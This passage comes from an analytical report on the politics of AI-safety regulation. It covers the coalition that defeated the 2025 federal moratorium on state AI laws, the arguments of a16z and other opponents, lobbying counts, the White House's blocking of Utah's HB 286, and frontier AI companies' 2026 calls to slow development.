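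| Opponents of data centres | Lower power bills; no large site nearby | Slower growth in computing power | Satisfied if the company builds elsewhere |
| Left-wing populists | Less power for the richest companies | Binding rules for those companies | Prefer antitrust cases to tests of models |
| Right-wing populists | Protection from Big Tech for children, workers and conservatives | Government vetting of models before release | Share a party with the industry's strongest supporters |
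| AI ethics researchers | Fair treatment by systems already in use | Outside scrutiny of companies | Many think talk of extinction distracts from present harms |

Even these groups are divided. Gage reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not got its builders, teachers and performers to agree on a position on AI. A campaign that put "labour" on its spectrum of allies as a single entry would be treating a divided group as if it were united, which Training for Change warns against.

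Christians disagree too. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes a letter to the White House from a group of ministers who did "not want to see the AI revolution slowing". It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, on a belief among evangelicals that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose superintelligence even if engineers could make it perfectly safe, so a conservative church may be a firmer ally than a union on that one demand.

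Right-wing populists face a different difficulty. Republicans who turn against AI companies endanger the alliance between Trump's base and the technology investors who joined it, as Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs*. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* says the sceptics' proposals are sometimes vague, especially on labour. The clearer ones would limit children's access to chatbots or restrict the building of data centres.

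### Leicht's separate groups

Leicht opposes a mass movement for AI safety but favours one kind of alliance: many separate organisations, each speaking for one group of people about something they already care about, such as work or copyright. His model is Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored California's frontier AI bills. He thinks it has made progress by combining its standing as a voice for young people with legislation against child sexual abuse material.

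Advocates of other causes would find it hard to take over an organisation with one narrow cause of its own. Officials would also be less likely to blame AI-safety experts for its actions, since they would not see it as an AI-safety group. It could still support those experts in any political fight where their interests matched.

Encode fits this description only partly. It sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, which were both about catastrophic risk, so an official who looked up the bills' sponsors would find it among the AI-safety groups. A narrow group also brings its own disputes into an alliance. According to Gage, Encode and the child-safety group Fairplay want companies to check users' ages, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, regards this as an identity checkpoint on the internet. If AI-safety donors funded dozens of such groups, opponents could also call them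 manufactured, an accusation Leicht fears a mass movement would face.

### How the moratorium fell

The largest test of an alliance so far came in 2025, when Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's main tax and spending bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea the year before, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The White House, the leaders of both chambers and much of the technology industry supported the moratorium, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

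The House passed the bill before most opponents had noticed the moratorium. In the Senate, budget bills need only a simple majority, but every provision must concern the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. The link to grants backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Cruz's text provided $500 million for AI, but opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme.

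The opponents had little in common:

- Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to losing the power to protect their citizens.
- Some 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republican, asked Congress to drop the provision, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports. One opponent, the Texas senator Angela Paxton, had just helped pass a law to protect children from AI, and the Texas legislature would not meet again for two years.
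- Bereaved parents wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia, who is suing a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.
- Country musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.
- Right-wing populists wanted to punish Big Tech, which many of them accused of suppressing conservative speech during the pandemic. The activist Mike Davis told listeners to Steve Bannon's show to ring their senators and reject an "AI amnesty".
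- The Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would be enough. Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed it from early on, and Woolf also counts Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state is home to the country music industry, was the loudest Republican critic.

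On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz for a five-year moratorium that would spare laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that Blackburn also hoped Cruz would help advance a separate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. But the new text protected state laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

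Late that night LawAI, a legal research institute, published an analysis showing that this wording might defeat the exemptions. Other groups sent the analysis to the Senate leadership on Monday. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that the moratorium could still apply to the ELVIS Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The child-safety group Common Sense Media complained that nobody had consulted it. Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office.

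By Monday night Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, with Cruz voting for it. The one vote against came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed Trump's wider bill (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

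The analysis and the telephone calls probably worked together, and their effects are hard to separate because both reached Blackburn within a day. The lawyers showed that the deal would not protect the people Blackburn had promised to protect, and Bannon and Davis showed that it would anger conservatives. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, explains the decision as a defence of "children, creators, and conservatives".

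The president was a target too. Davis claims to have texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Cruz says Trump called the compromise "terrific" on the Monday night. In the Maxwell School's *Zhang weighs in on the AI moratorium defeat in MIT Technology Review*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang offers another explanation for the defeat: the administration may have been willing to give up the moratorium so that the rest of the bill could pass by 4 July.

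The final vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a reporter who counted only three likely Republican rebels after Blackburn had left the deal, one short of the number needed. He also quotes Neil Chilson, who considered the fight very close. According to Chilson, Republican leaders arranged a unanimous vote once the deal had collapsed, to reunite their party before the vote on the whole bill. An organiser would therefore be badly wrong to count 99 senators as supporters of AI regulation.

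### What the safety groups won

Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI with building much of the coalition against the moratorium, but calls its defeat a victory for opponents of Big Tech more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been ready to accept a moratorium that spared laws protecting children and artists, so Transformer's writer bet that a moratorium only on laws like SB 1047, which dealt solely with extreme risks, would have passed. Mowshowitz noticed that hardly anyone had mentioned catastrophic risk openly. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came close when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

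Even so, the safety groups got something they badly wanted. The alliance kept state AI laws possible without persuading any senator that AI could cause human extinction. A moratorium could have blocked California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law in the following months.

But blocking a provision is easier than passing a law. Mowshowitz argues that people who oppose a bad bill can honestly raise every objection to it, including those that matter little to them, and need to change only a few votes, while people who want a good bill have to explain what it is for. Amba Kak, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*, thought everyone could easily agree on what they did not want, but would find it harder to say what they did want.

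### Holding the coalition together

The same groups came together again that autumn, when Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Steve Scalise gave up in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the result to a coalition of child-safety groups, MAGA figures, AI-safety advocates and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders. By the end, the head of a group funded by AI investors was endorsing more federal regulation than the industry had been willing to consider six months earlier.

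Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to sue states over these laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argued that a president had no power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC was an ally for the safety groups, with legal expertise and its own reason to oppose the order.

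The coalition protected the states' right to regulate but did not control how states used it. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices to the public. EPIC said the change removed many safety and testing requirements.

A harder test followed in June, when Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft federal bill. It would have required the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits twice a year, which many AI-safety groups want. In return, it would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI and moved the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. States would have kept their powers over civil rights, labour, copyright and privacy. Much like the Blackburn–Cruz deal, the draft left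 alone much of what the other allies cared about and took most from the safety groups.

Unions and consumer groups still rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This counts against the fear that allies will leave as soon as a bill spares their own concerns. But it is not a clean test, because the draft would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which matters to artists. The safety groups did not all break away for the sake of the audits either. One said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

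In November Trahan proposed that the draft's successor override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Encode and its partners could claim some credit, because they had petitioned for her to reject preemption. But Democrats had just won the House, which gave Trahan less reason to compromise with Republicans.

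### A statement, a march and 41 ballots

Other alliances have formed around demands closer to AI safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice, and Bannon.

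Bannon's wing of the Republican Party fears that advanced AI will give unelected companies too much power and weaken national sovereignty, according to Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?*. The statement shows that people with such different reasons can endorse a central safety demand without changing it. Endorsing the statement required much less of them than the moratorium fight did, since nobody had to vote, spend money or give up another demand.

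In London, PauseAI organised its February 2026 march with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on the harms AI already causes. Each brought about half of the 300 marchers, so working together roughly doubled the turnout. The alliance may also have softened PauseAI's message, which could explain the complaint that PauseAI's own speaker didn't mention human extinction.

Opponents of data centres have won far more votes than either group. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that American voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Gage adds that the measures were local, in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio, and that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. People in both parties dislike data centres. In a summer survey that Gage cites, 61% of voters opposed having one near their home and 14% supported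 it.

Some AI Populists hope to use opposition to data centres to win broader AI regulation. They expect that slowing construction would make politicians more open to regulating AI and companies more willing to negotiate. Others in the faction think AI regulation shouldn't be tied to the fight over data centres. Construction unions agree, because they want to protect their members' jobs.

Local opposition could slow AI development directly by limiting the computing power available to companies. Gage cites a count of 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. But a delayed project may still go ahead, and a company that loses one site can look for another.

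A vote against a data centre decides what a company may build in one place, but leaves the company free to train and release whatever it likes from its other sites. The vote could still lead to a safety rule in two ways. A company might accept independent testing in exchange for permission to build, or legislators might read the results as a demand to regulate AI in general. Whether either has happened is an open question. A researcher would have to find a safety rule and show that its supporters had data centres in mind. The NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, is little help because it asked about the two subjects together.

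### Whether one concern crowds out another

People who work on AI's present harms have long complained that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from them. If they are right, they have a good reason to refuse an alliance with AI-safety groups. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British.

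Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments they also asked how likely each harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

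The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the answers, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Question | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
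| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A negative figure for immediate harm would suggest that existential headlines distracted people from it, and only one figure is negative. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated immediate harms as 0.42 points less serious, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third study did not reproduce it. In every group of that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

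These results should reassure a group that wants to talk about extinction without harming its allies' cause, at least in public opinion. But they don't measure whether such talk diverts legislators' time or foundations' money from that cause. Both are limited in a way that public concern is not, and many of the complaints from AI ethics researchers are about them.

Safety groups have the opposite worry, that their allies' issues will crowd out concern about extinction. The main results of the experiments do not address this worry, but the legislative record gives some grounds for it. When Woolf asked Americans for Responsible Innovation about the future, its spokesman pointed to the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sharing sexual images, including deepfakes, without consent. The law had support from both parties and does nothing about catastrophic risk. A politician can satisfy many members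 of a broad coalition with measures like this.

The May 2026 letter in which Trump's allies called for the vetting of new models is evidence against the claim that such alliances dilute AI-safety groups' demands. Bannon had spent over a year warning about lost jobs, but he signed a demand that many AI-safety groups share. Steinhauser signed it too, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The signers had less influence over vetting than some of them had had over the moratorium in 2025, when Bannon and Davis needed to persuade only one senator, who already agreed with them about Big Tech. Even officials who favoured testing models had backed away from requiring government approval. *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Humans First, which led the letter, claims to represent Trump's base, but that a source told Axios nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

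## The opponents' case and their own map

Some of the people who resist AI-safety demands have plenty of influence in the White House, though Humans First may have had none. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen all have seats on the president's AI advisory council, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, which campaigns against the power of money in politics. Their access doesn't make their arguments wrong, and several are good, though they count against some demands much more than others.

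### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), says it speaks for "Little Tech", its name for start-ups. Its main argument is that when a state passes an AI law, a small company has to take engineers off its product to comply, while a large competitor can absorb the cost. If dozens of states pass different laws, the small company has to do this repeatedly. The firm says such laws may burden large platforms but could "cripple Little Tech". By its count, states proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in a single year.

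a16z also thinks many of these proposals wrongly set rules for building models instead of punishing people who use them to do harm. Its proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, would have Congress govern how companies develop models, while states kept enforcing their own laws against fraud, discrimination and harm to children. The firm argues that state laws that go further may be unconstitutional, because courts can strike down a state law if its burden on trade with other states outweighs its benefits.

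Most bills never become law, and the ones that AI-safety groups care about largely exempt start-ups. SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. The opponents' argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's original AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by many kinds of AI system. State laws can also converge, as New York's and California's did, although Illinois then went further than both.

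Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the total cost. In *The Evidence Gap*, an article for a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. Without that data, it is also hard to check whether the costs would cripple anyone.

### Competition with China

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in early 2025, a16z's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, told Marketplace (2025) that the United States was at a "Sputnik moment" and could not compete if each state had a different law. Leading the Future, the super PAC that a16z helps fund, promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Fortune (2025) reported. Its leaders connect competition with China to jobs as well as security.

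The argument about competition with China is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. American law does not bind Chinese companies, so they could catch up while American companies paused. Most campaigns for a pause therefore ask for an international agreement. The argument is much weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan, because writing one takes a frontier AI company little time compared with training a model.

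Nvidia has a different interest in China because it wants to sell chips there. It raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, while the government was blocking sales of its best chips to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. President Trump relaxed the ban that July and lifted it in December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that America gains if Chinese developers depend on American chips. Someone who thinks the AI race with China is decisive could equally conclude that America should not export them, so a campaign should not assume that everyone who mentions China wants the same policy.

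### Large companies and open models

Opponents also charge that safety rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Compliance costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, so it burdens the small one more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Carney (2026) goes further in a conservative newspaper column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that companies don't need to capture the rules because "Big Business has custody, as the father of the regulations".

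The charge fits some of the record. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, and OpenAI now asks for mandatory national requirements. But Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if such laws protect them. OpenAI's president also helps to fund Leading the Future, which weakens the group's claim to speak for small companies. The charge is more plausible against licensing than against disclosure, because a new company might need a licence before it had earned anything, whereas a disclosure law with a revenue threshold would exempt it until its revenue reached that level.

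Open models, which anyone can download and run, create a harder conflict. A start-up can build on one without depending on a larger rival, and a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* lists keeping them open among its aims. Nvidia gains too, because everyone who runs a model needs chips. Developers of open models have particular reason to fear laws that make them liable for misuse, since they cannot control what people do with the copies.

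Advocates of regulation reply that this loss of control is the danger. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer cannot recall it. As a compromise with developers, SB 1047 would have required a shutdown switch only for copies they still controlled. Developers could have complied, but the rule left out the copies that most worried the bill's supporters. Legislators can limit such rules to the most capable models, but they still have to choose between openness and control for those models.

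### Doubts about catastrophe

Some opponents doubt that the risks justify new law. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argued in Fortune that policymakers should rely on evidence, "not existential angst" (Casado, 2024, *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*). The firm judges AI by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. The firm argues in its roadmap that AI helps defenders of computer systems as well as attackers, and so adds no new risk overall.

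That conclusion does not follow, because equal help for attackers and defenders can still leave more people harmed. Attackers need to find only one weakness, while a hospital or a water company may take months to install a repair. The argument is weaker still for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a virus takes to spread.

But in its roadmap, a16z also suggests that a federal office should test whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, or escape human control. AI-safety groups want such tests too, but they would also require companies to hand over their models, which the roadmap does not mention. The two sides disagree partly about the burden of proof, since advocates want evidence that a model is safe before a company releases it, and opponents want evidence of danger before they accept restrictions.

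Trump has gone further than a16z and called concerns about AI a "HOAX" (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*).

Zuckerberg accepts that safety matters but would leave it to each company. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports his reasoning that a company can pause by itself if it is worried, and that customers will push it to make its models safe. Customer pressure works for faults that customers notice, such as an assistant that deletes their files. It works less well when the people harmed never bought the product, because the company can't lose them as customers. Brad Carson, who heads the pro-regulation group Public First Action, told CNBC that companies can't just release powerful models "into the wild with no government concern".

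### Three kinds of opponent

These people do not all oppose the same thing, and a campaign that treats them as one group will misjudge what each would accept.

| What they oppose | Who comes closest | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Any binding safety rule | Zuckerberg and Trump, in their statements of September 2026 | Voluntary commitments |
| State rules on how companies build models | a16z, Leading the Future | One federal law, with some disclosure and protection for children |
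| A pause, but not transparency | OpenAI, loosely | Testing, incident reports and a slower pace |

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies formalised the voluntary approach by signing an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before, and few advocacy groups could get a president to sign on to an idea that quickly.

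Opponents in the second row are the easiest to misread. Someone who objects only to having fifty different state laws should be willing to accept one strict national law, but the national standard a16z proposes is not strict. It would have developers disclose who built a model, when they released it, what it is for, which languages it supports and its terms of use. None of this would tell the public how a company plans to prevent a catastrophe. When an opponent asks for a national standard, a campaign needs to ask what the standard would require.

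Leading the Future supports New York's final RAISE Act, which includes reporting duties, and says it wants a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Its rival, the Public First network, supports tighter rules and has fought preemption, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Both networks therefore favour some safeguards and could accept some preemption, but they disagree about how much protection Congress must provide before it takes power away from the states.

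### The map from the other side

Leading the Future has not published a strategy chart, but an outsider can fill in most of the columns from what the network and its funders say and do.

| Column | The campaign for preemption |
|---|---|
| Goal | One federal law that overrides state rules on developing AI |
| Resources | A super PAC, an advertising group called Build American AI, and lobbyists |
| Constituency | Start-ups and their investors; the main donors are investors and technology executives |
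| Allies | White House officials, Republican leaders in Congress, large technology companies |
| Opponents | State legislators and governors of both parties, child-safety groups, unions, AI-safety groups |
| Primary targets | Trump, and the leaders and committee chairs who decide what reaches a vote in Congress |
| People to deter | State legislators who sponsor AI bills, such as Alex Bores and Doug Fiefia |
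| Tactics | Lobbying, advertising, election spending, lawsuits against state laws |

The chart has no row for bystanders, but state legislators outside the fight may be the most important audience for the tactics. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, who could not have blocked preemption from the New York legislature. A legislator in another state watching this might decide that sponsoring a similar bill was not worth the trouble. In McAlevey's terms, the network used one person to show many others how high the disruption cost could be.

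The campaign's primary targets will change in January, when the Democrats take over the House and the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, loses control of its timetable. The campaign will then need Democratic leaders as well as the president, so its habit of funding candidates from both parties looks prudent.

### How many lobbyists

Counts of AI lobbyists differ widely because they measure different things. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people reported lobbying the federal government on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The study counted anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles, including lobbyists for hospitals and shops. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Meta with 55, a16z with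 42 and Nvidia with 28.

A narrower count covers everyone who lobbied, on any subject, for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or OpenAI. These six companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and 324 in the second, according to Issue One. Alphabet had 111 of the 324 and Meta had 86. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company.

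Anthropic, which asks for binding rules, spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, against Nvidia's $1.25 million. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI therefore overstated the imbalance when he told POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Companies and their trade groups still plainly outnumber everyone else. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, and found 5,016 for business and 1,094 for unions, universities, advocacy groups and other organisations. The disclosures don't record which side each client took, so nobody can turn these figures into a count of opponents.

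### One sentence to Utah

In the clearest case of pressure on a state legislature, the White House opposed Utah's HB 286 with almost no effort. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google employee, introduced the bill in early 2026. It would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, and it would have protected whistleblowers. PYMNTS notes that it capped penalties at $1 million and passed its committee unanimously. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) made the conservative case for the bill, which created no new agency and gave private citizens no right to sue.

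White House officials spoke to Fiefia several times and urged him to drop the bill. They told him that no change would satisfy them, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. On 12 February the White House sent the Republican majority leader of the state Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), stating that the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

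The memo included no reasons. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them (KUER, 2026). Trump's own order of December 2025 had listed child safety as an exception to its campaign against state laws. Carson, also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the memo proof that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way". Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that on 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure.

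The bill died in the Utah Senate. The memo was probably decisive, since a committee had unanimously backed the bill before it, though legislators may have had private doubts. The White House chose well in targeting the majority leader, who could stop the bill without persuading its sponsor. Officials also called the bill unfixable, which ruled out the kind of bargaining that had produced SB 53 in California.

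Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, reported that Utah legislators were still advancing bills on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships. These narrower bills on personal harms outlasted Fiefia's bill, which had combined child safety with frontier safety.

The pressure failed as a deterrent. Fiefia ran for the state Senate, attacked AI super PACs and their rich donors during the campaign, and ousted a sitting senator. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* quotes his promise to keep working on the same issues in the Senate. By September, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, was asking Congress for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protections similar to those in HB 286.

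### Subpoenas and questions about money

OpenAI used a lawsuit in 2025 to investigate its critics. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company from becoming a more conventional business, and Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. In October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home. In it, OpenAI requested his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

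Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for an outside campaign. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages to legislators, and Encode was lobbying for SB 53 when the subpoena arrived. Even a group with nothing to hide has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and that is a serious cost for a small non-profit.

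Critics can fairly question both sides about their money. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, although Anthropic has announced that it gave the group $20 million, which the group is not allowed to spend on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the wider Public First network. Opponents can therefore present part of the safety movement as one company's lobbying operation. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants limits on political spending, counts Anthropic's money together with money from OpenAI and a16z's founders. Groups that publish their donors and take nothing from AI companies are less exposed to this criticism.

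### Neutralising and dividing opponents

A campaign neutralises an opponent by getting it to stop fighting the demand, whether or not it changes its mind. The campaign can reduce what the opponent stands to lose or make the fight too damaging for it to continue. A campaign divides opponents by separating people who have been acting together, usually by finding a demand that hurts some of them much less than others.

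The RAISE Act is the best example of neutralising an opponent with a concession, since the weaker final version won Leading the Future's support. But the group still opposed Bores. In April 2026 advocacy groups tried a different method, urging Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). If candidates come to see the money as an embarrassment, Leading the Future has less to offer them.

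Republicans are the most divided. Besides Cox and the 50 state legislators, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has insisted on his state's right to regulate AI. KSL's *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026) reported that in September the Utah senator broke with Trump to call for hearings with AI executives. Safety groups helped widen this split but did not create it. Many of these Republicans were defending state power or children, and the White House's refusal to discuss HB 286 gave them another grievance. The technology companies also split over whether to slow down.

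Opponents use the same method. The Blackburn–Cruz deal was one attempt to split the safety groups from their allies. The a16z roadmap could also split them, since it would keep state laws on harm to children but move regulation of frontier models to Congress. The memo to Utah opposed a bill with child-protection duties two months after Trump had promised to leave child safety to the states, which gave the allies new reason to distrust such offers.

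## Whether AI companies are allies, opponents or targets

The technology companies' disagreement over whether to slow AI development also divided the safety movement. On 12 September 2026, within nine hours of one another, the heads of four frontier AI companies called for slower development. Advocates who had wanted this for years soon disagreed about how to treat the executives. Some wanted to help the more careful companies stay ahead of the rest, while others wanted those companies to stop and their staff to resign.

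### The calls to slow down

Earlier that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

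Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed soon after noon. That evening Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

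Their promises fell well short of a pause. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work in its offices, with badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also wanted democratic governments to help companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he hoped for agreements with authoritarian states, beginning with a ban on uses such as making biological weapons. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be much harder to get. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

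President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture or playing election politics. The protesters outside the companies' offices also asked them to slow down without waiting for the government.

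On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect the files that contain it from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

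*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would agree on the limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but objected that companies could easily game this measure.

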